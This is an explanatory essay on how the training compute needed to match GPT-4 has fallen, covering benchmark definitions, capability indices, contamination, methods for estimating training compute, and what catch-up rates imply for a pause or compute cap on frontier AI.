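# How much less training compute it takes to match GPT-4, and what that predicts for a paused AI frontier

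## GPT-4, training compute and the question of catching up

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. The American company OpenAI released it in March 2023. Outsiders estimate that its training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train it, was about 2×10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Since then, other developers, including Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek and Microsoft, have matched GPT-4's scores on standard tests with far less compute. How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls affects who can build a model with that ability, and how soon.

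GPT-4 accepts text and images and produces text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, hardware or training compute, citing competition and safety, so all public figures for its training compute are estimates.

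GPT-4's level became a yardstick almost at once, and one of its first uses was to define a pause. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a Future of Life Institute open letter dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. For about a year afterwards, no rival clearly matched the model. Then four vendors released models near or above its level within four weeks, as Willison recorded in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (2024). Because the level stood for so long and so many developers then reached it, it left better data than a level overtaken within a month would have.

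A training run of GPT-4's size is no longer a large undertaking for the largest companies. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs a month. The original took 90 to 100 days. This change comes from growth in hardware, which increases the number of operations a developer can run. A developer who is catching up can also gain separately from reductions in the number of operations needed to match GPT-4.

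### What training compute buys

A language model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. There are often many billions of them. Developers set these numbers by training the model on text, which they first cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the main training run, or pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Processing each token takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use, so the compute for the run is roughly proportional to that number multiplied by the number of tokens processed.

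After the main training run, developers refine the model in post-training, using selected examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This stage seems to have had little effect on GPT-4's exam results. OpenAI found that the model did equally well on multiple-choice questions, on average, before and after it. The compute used in the main run is therefore a fair measure of the compute needed to reach GPT-4's test scores. It is a weaker measure for recent models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use.

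Discussions of models that need less compute often use three more terms. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anybody can download, run and train further. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, called the active parameters, to process each token, so it can have many parameters without needing the compute to use them all at every step. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher" model, and it can greatly reduce training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The 3% figure doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher.

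More compute gives better models with a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. The one that OpenAI fitted for GPT-4 has the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and C is the training compute. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as compute rises, towards a floor c that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI fitted the curve to small models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and it predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. Because compute enters as a power, each tenfold increase removes the same proportion of the loss that remains above the floor. Equal steps forward take ever larger amounts of compute.

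Test scores, which are less abstract than loss, also rise with compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. After adjusting for release date and developer, they found that ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a model's score by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%.

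On a graph with compute along the bottom and capability up the side, this relation is a rising line. A better algorithm or a better selection of training text shifts the line to the left, so a given capability takes less compute and a given amount of compute yields more capability. Epoch AI illustrates the second effect with two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. They took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

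### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the increase in the highest capability attainable with a given amount of compute as methods improve. A hypothetical example shows how the two can differ.

Suppose a leading developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and it scores 100 on a capability index (a single score that combines many tests). A year later, a smaller developer's model also scores 100, with 10^24 FLOP. This 10× fall in the compute needed to reach the same score is catch-up progress. In the same year, the leader uses its own improved methods to train another 10^25 FLOP model, which scores 110. The ten-point gain is frontier progress. To express it in compute, we estimate how much the leader's earlier methods would have needed to score 110. If they would have needed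 3×10^25 FLOP, frontier progress was 3× that year, while catch-up progress was 10×.

Catch-up progress is much easier to measure than frontier progress because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how a model with old methods and three times the compute would perform, and nobody has trained that model. Researchers usually estimate its performance by training a series of smaller models with the old methods and extending the curve upwards, so the estimate is only as accurate as the extrapolation.

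The distinction would hardly matter if every improvement shifted the line by the same distance at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a model of this kind, in which capability equals k·ln(C) + b, where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the methods. When b rises by Δb in a year, capability at fixed compute rises by Δb, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). In the paper's central estimate, Δb is about 0.3 units a year, which corresponds to a fall of about 6× a year in the compute needed for a fixed capability.

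The line probably does not shift so neatly. A follower can distil the leader's model or use it to write training data. The follower also knows that the target is reachable, and often has a fair idea of how the leader reached it. None of this helps the leader advance. On the other hand, additional compute may bring so little improvement at the frontier that a better method is worth more there than anywhere else.

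Evidence from Mertens and colleagues suggests that, at least in recent years, the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score has been a very poor measure of how fast better methods advance the frontier. Between October 2022 and March 2025, the training compute of the top-scoring models in their data grew nearly 5,000-fold, and they attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute, with better methods contributing modestly. Over the same period, the compute needed to reach a fixed, rather low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers and close to 8,000-fold with small developers included, so the result depends heavily on which models are counted. The data end just as post-training was becoming more important, so compute's share of frontier performance may be different today.

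*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets every developer get more out of the compute it has. In the paper's illustration, a large investor is the first to attain some capability. Further efficiency improvements later bring that capability within the budget of a second developer with moderate means, but by then the large investor can afford a substantially higher level of performance.

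### Two kinds of pause

A pause would keep the leading developers at a fixed level of capability. The practical question is how long developers with less compute would then take to reach it.

Leading companies now discuss restraint of this kind in public. In November, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). A few weeks later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) gave Anthropic's response to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and that each commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The time gained from such a commitment depends partly on the developers who have not made it.

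How soon others catch up during a pause depends heavily on who stops. If only the leaders do, other developers can still train models as large as they can afford. They catch up by buying more chips while the compute needed to match the leaders falls, and they can keep going once they have drawn level. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judge that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These rough estimates are for the strongest remaining rival, which may start quite close to the leaders, so they are little guide to how long a developer with a hundredth of the leaders'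 compute would take.

The alternative is a compute cap, a limit on the training compute any developer may use for one model. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated training compute, and requiring official approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Under such a cap, a richer developer can no longer get ahead by paying for a bigger run. But models trained within the cap can still improve. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit to become more capable, potentially much more, even before an agreement could take effect, so they would also restrict some research.

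Under a cap set below the size of existing models, developers first make catch-up progress towards a level that somebody reached before the cap, and they may have older, stronger models to learn from. Past that level they have no stronger models to learn from, and their pace depends on frontier progress. A yearly fall in required compute measured during catch-up may not continue afterwards.

Falling requirements also make a cap harder to enforce. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that governments would have to keep lowering the limit as dangerous models came within reach of smaller runs, and that such runs would eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, control through compute would probably be infeasible. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that as requirements shrank, the search for hidden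 facilities would fail first, while inspectors could still supervise known ones. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, but may miss smaller ones.

How soon any of this would happen depends on how fast the required compute falls, and researchers disagree widely about that. Barnett notes that estimates range from about 3× to 60× a year. If the requirement fell steadily by 3× a year, a developer with one hundredth of the required compute and no prospect of getting more would wait a little over four years. At 60× a year, the wait would be between thirteen and fourteen months.

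## Deciding what counts as matching GPT-4

How fast the compute needed to match GPT-4 has fallen depends on what counts as a match. OpenAI has offered several models under the GPT-4 name, testers have prompted them in different ways, and a model can equal GPT-4 at arithmetic while knowing far less history. A lower standard makes the fall look faster, because small models meet it sooner. The natural reference point is the March 2023 model. The estimate of 2×10^25 FLOP applies to that model, so the scores should come from it too.

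### The scores of the original model

OpenAI published GPT-4's results on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that other developers also report. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, which has four-option questions from 57 subjects, with five solved examples in the prompt before each question. It scored 92.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with worked examples in the prompt and the model writing out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). It scored 67.0% on HumanEval with no examples. In that test, a model writes short Python functions and a program checks whether they work.

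OpenAI's report has no scores for two harder tests that later comparisons often use. *ChatGLM* (2024), a technical report on a family of Chinese models, lists 52.9% for the original GPT-4 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 35.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its other figures for that model match OpenAI's to the decimal, so they probably come from OpenAI's report and not from new tests. *ChatGLM* also gives scores for two later versions, both called GPT-4 Turbo.

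| Test | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4% | 84.7% | 86.7% |
| GSM8K | 92.0% | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| HumanEval | 67.0% | 83.7% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 52.9% | 64.3% | 73.4% |
| GPQA | 35.7% | 42.5% | 49.3% |

The three versions of GPT-4 score almost the same on MMLU, but the last scores more than 20 points higher than the first on HumanEval and MATH. A developer who claims to match "GPT-4" at programming could therefore mean a HumanEval score of 67% or 88%.

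The way a test is set up can change a score as much as a new model version does. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested GPT-4o, a later and generally stronger model than GPT-4, and recorded 82.9% on the competition problems in MATH but only 68.7% on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. OpenAI had reported 92.0% on GSM8K for the original GPT-4. A model that does so well on competition problems should not fail almost a third of grade-school ones, so the prompt or the way the software read the answers is a more likely cause than a real weakness in arithmetic. Anyone who compared the two GSM8K scores would conclude that GPT-4o had not reached GPT-4's level.

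Scores on smaller tests have more random error. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 67% has a standard error of almost four percentage points, and a model that scores 62% may be just as good. MMLU has well over ten thousand questions, so its standard error is only about 0.3 points. Small gaps in MMLU scores are therefore real differences, even when developers describe them as near-equality. *ChatGLM*, the GLM-4 developers' own paper, reports that the model achieved 96.3% of GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU. That is a score of about 83%, with nearly a quarter more wrong answers than GPT-4.

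### One benchmark, human votes or an index

A single benchmark is the simplest measure. Anybody can rerun it, and its score is easy to interpret, but it separates models only within a limited range. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did no better than guessing. Above that amount, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points. Guessing earns 25% on a four-option test, so GPT-4's 35.7% is only about 11 points better than chance. If Denain's relation is a fair guide, the 13.6 points between the original GPT-4 and the Turbo version of April 2024 correspond to more than a tenfold difference in compute. Near the top of a test, a few mislabelled questions can keep even an excellent model from a perfect score, and the remaining differences mean little.

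Human votes avoid the fixed list of questions. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to those of chess players. On the usual Elo scale, model A's expected share of wins against model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a model's rating. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 174 points gives 73%, and another 174 points gives 88%. *General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, accepts that these steps have a real meaning as chances of winning but points out that they have none outside the contest.

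Relying on visitors' votes is a serious limitation when measuring the compute needed to match GPT-4. Visitors may prefer an answer for its length or layout, and their questions change from year to year. Most requests are also easy enough for many models to answer well, so a small model with a pleasant style can win votes against a more knowledgeable one. The ratings are a good measure of which model people like to use, but they aren't based on a fixed exam that a developer could use to show that it had reached GPT-4's level.

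The capability index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses nearly the same mathematics as the Elo ratings, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. The formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50% on it.

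The paper fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with a small penalty for extreme values. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models link them through shared benchmarks. The formula does not fix the scale, because adding the same number to every C and D does not change any predicted score. The paper therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of which word a pronoun refers to, at 0 and its slope at 1.

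On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o mini 1.66 and GPT-4o 1.77. For GPT-4 on WinoGrande, the formula gives

σ(1 × (1.60 − 0)) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.60)) ≈ 0.83

or 83%. The same sum gives 84% for GPT-4o mini and 85% for GPT-4o, so WinoGrande hardly separates them. On a harder, steeper test the gaps widen. With a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3 (invented numbers), the three models would score 23%, 27% and 33%.

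These distances are small, but they matter for compute. Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year in the paper's data, so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini is about six weeks of progress, and a different selection of benchmarks might well reverse the order of the two models. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o is 0.17 units. On the paper's central estimate of the gain from added compute, a model would need about 2.7 times as much training compute to match GPT-4o as to match GPT-4, if methods stayed the same.

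Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a different scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. It illustrates slope with two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI warns that a single ECI value means nothing by itself and that it may revise the two fixed points, so an ECI value cannot be compared with the 1.60 above.

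*General capability* objects that the spacing of such an index comes from its modelling assumptions, and compares it to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This is right, but it matters less for studying catch-up than for studying how fast the frontier advances. Deciding whether a small model has reached GPT-4's level requires knowing only whether its capability is above or below GPT-4's, which does not depend on the size of a unit elsewhere on the scale.

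The assumption that one number describes a model is a bigger problem. *A Rosetta Stone* found that its single number predicted actual scores well on benchmarks with plenty of data, though there were exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that asks where a photograph was taken. So two models with the same index score can have quite different strengths, and the difference may be large for very small models.

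### An index that changes its tests

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes another widely used index, which averages benchmark scores without fitting a curve. Version 3.0, in use from September to December 2025, gave equal weight to ten tests. They covered academic questions (MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam), programming (LiveCodeBench and SciCode), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), following instructions (IFBench), reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) and multi-step work with software tools (Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom). GPT-4 scored 21.5 out of 100.

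That figure applies only to version 3.0. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 4.0 dropped three of the ten tests in January 2026. By October, when version 5.0 came out, the rest had also been removed or replaced. The changes were meant to keep the index hard enough for the best models, and they lowered scores even though the models had not become worse. When version 4.0 came out, VentureBeat reported that the top models, which had scored 73 on the old version, scored 50 or below on the new one.

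Comparing scores across versions can give absurd results. Raschka's (2026) gallery of model designs lists a score of 26.0 on version 5.0 for Mistral Large 4, a 2026 model. GPT-4's 21.5 comes from entirely different tests, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest a gain of only 4.5 points in more than three years. Even a small revision can change scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the models that grade some of the answers, and scores rose slightly.

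Re-scoring every old model on the newest version would solve the problem, but this rarely happens. Of the 87 models in Raschka's gallery that have a page on the Artificial Analysis website, only 15 had a total score on version 5.0 by early November. A long series therefore has to use a frozen version. Version 3.0 includes tests of skills that few developers trained for in 2023, such as using software tools over many steps. The original GPT-4 could also read only about 8,000 tokens at a time in its standard form, so it had little chance on questions about long documents. The score of 21.5 therefore probably understates GPT-4's ability at the tasks people used it for in 2023, which makes it easier to match. Artificial Analysis has also labelled some scores of older models as estimates until it runs its own tests, so the early end of any series is less certain.

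### EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a very small model above the line

In July 2025 the South Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. It scored over 25 on the late-2025 index, well above GPT-4's score. The model matches GPT-4 if the index is the definition, but few people who had used both would expect it to replace GPT-4.

Part of the explanation is that EXAONE can work as a reasoning model, writing out many intermediate steps before it answers. This uses more compute when the model is run, but provides ability that would otherwise have to come from training. Artificial Analysis allows other models up to 16,384 tokens for an answer, but lets a reasoning model use as many as its developer permits. Long reasoning helps most when an answer can be built and checked in steps, as in competition mathematics and programming. GPT-4 had no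 comparable training in reasoning at length. The small model's ability on hard competition problems is real, and it may well solve some that GPT-4 would get wrong.

An average also lets one strength offset several weaknesses. With ten equally weighted tests, a 35-point lead on AIME 2025 alone adds 3.5 points to the index, enough to raise it from GPT-4's 21.5 to 25. A model with that lead could score slightly below GPT-4 on several other tests and still have a higher index.

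GPT-4's most likely advantage is its knowledge of facts. Without a search engine, a model has to store every fact it knows in its parameters, and a model with 1.2 billion parameters almost certainly has much less room for them than GPT-4 had. Longer reasoning does not make up for missing facts, because a model cannot deduce something like the birthplace of a minor composer. Many everyday uses of GPT-4, such as answering questions about law, medicine, history or an obscure programming library, depend on stored facts.

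The late-2025 index could hardly detect such a gap. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond require some knowledge, but they are multiple-choice tests, and a model that reasons well can often rule out wrong options. Artificial Analysis added a dedicated test of recall, AA-Omniscience, only in version 4.0. It has thousands of factual questions with no options to choose from, and it measures both how many a model answers correctly and how often the model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. The same revision removed AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, two of the tests on which long reasoning helps most. A small reasoning model could easily compare differently with GPT-4 on the new version.

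The index score doesn't compare recall directly, so the case that GPT-4 has better recall rests on its size and the nature of the tests. That case is still strong enough to limit what EXAONE's score can prove. The score is good evidence that a tiny model can match GPT-4's average on a set of tests weighted towards reasoning, but poor evidence that it can do GPT-4's work. A model this small can also set the end point of the trend by itself in a calculation of the fall in compute, so the result needs checking with EXAONE left out.

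### Contamination and tuning to the tests

A model can also score high because its training data included the test questions. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident because benchmarks circulate on the web and developers train on web text. Tuning to a benchmark is a broader practice. A developer can do it without using the test questions, by training on many similar ones or publishing only favorable results.

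GPT-4 had also seen both test problems and practice questions during training. OpenAI found that a quarter of the HumanEval problems had appeared in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 scored 65.6% on the remaining problems and 67.0% on the full set, a difference well within the random error of such a small test. OpenAI also deliberately included questions from the training portions of GSM8K and MATH in GPT-4's training text. This was legitimate, because those portions exist for training. But it means GPT-4 had practised for GSM8K before scoring 92.0% on it, so a later model that did the same has no unfair advantage.

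The bias arises if later and smaller models have trained much more on benchmark questions or similar ones. There is reason to expect this, because benchmarks spread further across the web every year and developers of small models have a strong incentive to advertise scores above GPT-4's. For instance, the AIME 2025 problems had been public for about five months when LG released EXAONE. They could therefore have been in its training data, though this is not evidence that the model benefited from them.

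*A Rosetta Stone* tried to measure how much tuning to benchmarks inflates estimates of models' capabilities. It called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. It then estimated the models' capabilities twice, once from nine optimized-for benchmarks and once from ten that none of those developers had reported, and repeated the comparison using different benchmarks as the fixed point of the scale. If developers were tuning heavily to the benchmarks they report, their models should look clearly more capable on those benchmarks.

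They looked slightly more capable, by an average of 0.12 units, or between two and three months of progress at the frontier. The paper tested whether chance could explain this difference by randomly dividing the benchmarks into two groups many times and counting how often a difference at least as large appeared. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the difference was not statistically significant.

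This is mildly reassuring, but with only nine benchmarks on one side and ten on the other, the test could have missed a moderate effect. An effect of 0.12 units, if real, corresponds to a factor of two in training compute on the paper's central estimate. That factor would cancel out if all models gained equally from tuning, but if only the later models gained, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would look half as large as it is.

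The choice of benchmarks limits the result further. To compare tests of similar difficulty, the paper used only those created in 2024 or later. This excludes MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and GPQA, the tests on which developers most often claimed to have matched GPT-4. The definition of "optimized-for" is also rough, because a developer can tune a model to a test without publishing the score, or publish a score without any tuning. Most importantly for models like EXAONE, the 0.12 is an average over many models. A few heavily tuned small models would barely change it, yet they are the most likely to have matched GPT-4 with the least compute.

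### The best yardstick for measuring compute

A capability index is the best of the three measures for calculating the fall in compute, with the original GPT-4's score as the threshold. That score is 1.60 on the scale of *A Rosetta Stone* or 21.5 on version 3.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. Both indexes cover enough models to give a series over time, and a developer would have to tune a model to many tests at once to raise its score very far. Chatbot Arena helps show whether people find two models equally helpful, but its ratings depend on who visits the site and which other models are included.

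The two indices also err in different ways, so a rate that appears on both deserves more confidence than one that appears on only one. Version 3.0 has results for many recent small models, but it favours those that reason at length. The *Rosetta Stone* scale is a fairer measure of GPT-4 because it includes older tests on which GPT-4 did well, but its estimates for individual models are based on uneven sets of scores.

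GPT-4's score of 86.4% on MMLU is a useful extra check. The test is old and public, so contamination is a concern, but it covers many subjects, has little random error, and is harder than a set of mathematics problems for a model that can only reason. Matching GPT-4 on both an index and MMLU is much better evidence of equal ability than matching it on the index alone.

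## Estimating how much compute a model took to train

Measuring the fall in compute needed to match GPT-4 also requires knowing how much compute each model that reached its level took to train. Developers seldom publish that number, but many publish enough to estimate it, either from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on or from the chips used and how long they ran. When a developer publishes the inputs for both methods, the two estimates can be checked against each other.

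### Counting from parameters and tokens

The first method needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the way training works. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter.

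Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, is a simple case because it uses all its parameters for every token. Meta gives 70 billion parameters and "over 15 trillion tokens" in the model's documentation, so the estimate is

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or a little under a third of GPT-4's estimated compute.

The rule also reproduces figures that developers have published. For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, and so does the rule. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14×10^23 FLOP, and the rule gives 3.15×10^23. The developers probably used the same rule, so these matches are weaker evidence than they look, and an independent test has to start from the training hardware.

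For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, from April 2025, has about 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active ones, as its name indicates. The more exact figures from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, are 30.5 and 3.3 billion. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the training text came to about 36 trillion tokens. More than 30 trillion were general text, about 5 trillion had a higher share of science, code and reasoning, and the last few hundred billion were in long passages. The estimate is

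6 × (3.3 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP

or about a thirtieth of GPT-4's. Anyone who used the total number of parameters by mistake would get 6.6×10^24, more than nine times too much. Even rounding 3.3 billion down to the 3 billion in the name lowers the result by 9%.

### Counting from chips and hours

The second method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

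A chip's peak speed is the most operations it can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak used for training arithmetic. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

A developer can calculate utilisation by timing how fast the model processes its training text. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) does this for LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model that processed about 380 tokens a second on each of 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips. At six operations per parameter per token, each chip performed 148 trillion operations a second. The A100's peak is 312 trillion, so utilisation was about 47%. The paper's figure is 49%, probably because it also counts the work of comparing tokens with one another, which the six-operation estimate leaves out. Meta reports 38–43% for its largest Llama 3 model,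 which it trained on newer H100 chips.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model from December 2024, has unusually full documentation. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main training run took 2.664 million chip hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed, about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that developers usually quote. With an assumed utilisation of 40%, in the middle of Meta's range, the estimate is

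(2.664 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The first method, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The two methods would agree exactly if utilisation had been 35%. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated 2.9×10^24 from the model's internal dimensions. The three estimates are within about 30% of one another, which is close enough to measure a trend in which compute falls several-fold a year.

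Llama 3 70B fits less well. Meta reports 6.4 million H100 hours for it, which at 40% utilisation comes to 9.1×10^24 FLOP, almost half as much again as the first method gives. But Meta's hours are not an oddity. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 6 million chip hours for Apertus-70B, a Swiss model with the same number of parameters and about as many tokens. Dividing the first method's result by the chip hours gives the average speed each chip must have sustained:

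| Model | Compute from parameters and tokens | Chip hours | Average speed per chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3×10^24 | 6.4 million | 273 trillion a second | 28% |
| Apertus-70B | 6.3×10^24 | about 6 million | 292 trillion a second | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 | 2.66 million | 343 trillion a second | 35% |

Reported utilisation usually describes a run that is going smoothly, while chip hours can include stoppages. Meta counted 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone while training its largest Llama 3 model. Anyone who knows the chip hours but not the average utilisation must therefore allow for a range of about 28% to 43%, a factor of 1.5. When both parameters and tokens are public, the first method is better.

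When the token count isn't available, training compute can be estimated from GPU hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model but no token count. Assuming the same range of utilisation, the model took between 2.1 and 3.2×10^24 FLOP to train.

The second method can also give wrong estimates when definitions of speed or utilisation don't match. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high as for 16-bit numbers. Combining the 8-bit peak with a utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak would double the estimate. Some developers also count the operations that a chip repeats to save memory, so their formulas multiply by 8 where the usual rule multiplies by 6. Using a speed measured that way makes the estimate a third larger.

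### Where the figure for GPT-4 comes from

Without OpenAI's own inputs for either method, the estimate rests on unofficial accounts that circulated in mid-2023, which the company has never confirmed. They described about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at a utilisation of 32–36%. The middle of each range gives

25,000 × (95 × 86,400 seconds) × (312 × 10^12) × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

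Epoch AI, which also worked from hardware and duration, puts the figure at 2.1×10^25 and labels it low-precision.

The same accounts described a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, about 280 billion of them active, and 13 trillion training tokens. With these figures, the first method also gives 2.2×10^25. But the two sets of inputs circulated together, and whoever compiled them may have worked out one from the other, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had come from separate sources.

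Another check comes from Inflection, an American AI company, which reported that its Inflection-2.5 model took 40% of GPT-4's compute. If Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 is right, Inflection-2.5 took 8.4×10^24, but Inflection had already reported 1.0×10^25 for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI assumes that the newer model took at least as much as the older one. If the two took the same amount, GPT-4 took 2.5×10^25. But Inflection had no obvious access to OpenAI's records and may have relied on the same unofficial accounts.

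If those accounts are right, GPT-4's training compute was between 1.9×10^25 and 2.4×10^25 FLOP. If they are right about the chips and the training time but OpenAI matched LLaMA 65B's 49% utilisation, the compute was 3.1×10^25 FLOP. The number of chips could be wrong too. A value anywhere from 1×10^25 to 4×10^25 FLOP would not be very surprising, but one outside that range would mean the accounts were badly mistaken.

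An error of this size affects the yearly fall less than the total, because it is spread over the whole period. If GPT-4 took twice the estimated compute, a fall of 10× a year measured over two years becomes 10 × √2, or about 14×. If it took half, the fall becomes about 7×. Both changes are far too small to explain why published estimates range from 3× to 60×.

For some other closed models, Epoch AI has neither kind of input and estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models with known compute, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the closed model's score. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with errors ranging from 1.1× to 5×. The figure of 1.6×10^25 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus comes from this method.

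Compute estimates based on benchmark scores are useful for a list of large models but unsuitable for measuring how far compute requirements have fallen. They rely on a normal ratio of score to compute, and the measurement is meant to detect changes in that ratio. The estimate for an unusually efficient model is too high, which hides its efficiency. DeepSeek-V2, for example, took 1.0×10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 4.6×10^24.

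### What the usual count leaves out

Both methods normally count only the final pre-training run. Developing a model takes more compute than that, and some of the uncounted compute is a much larger share of the total for small models than for large ones.

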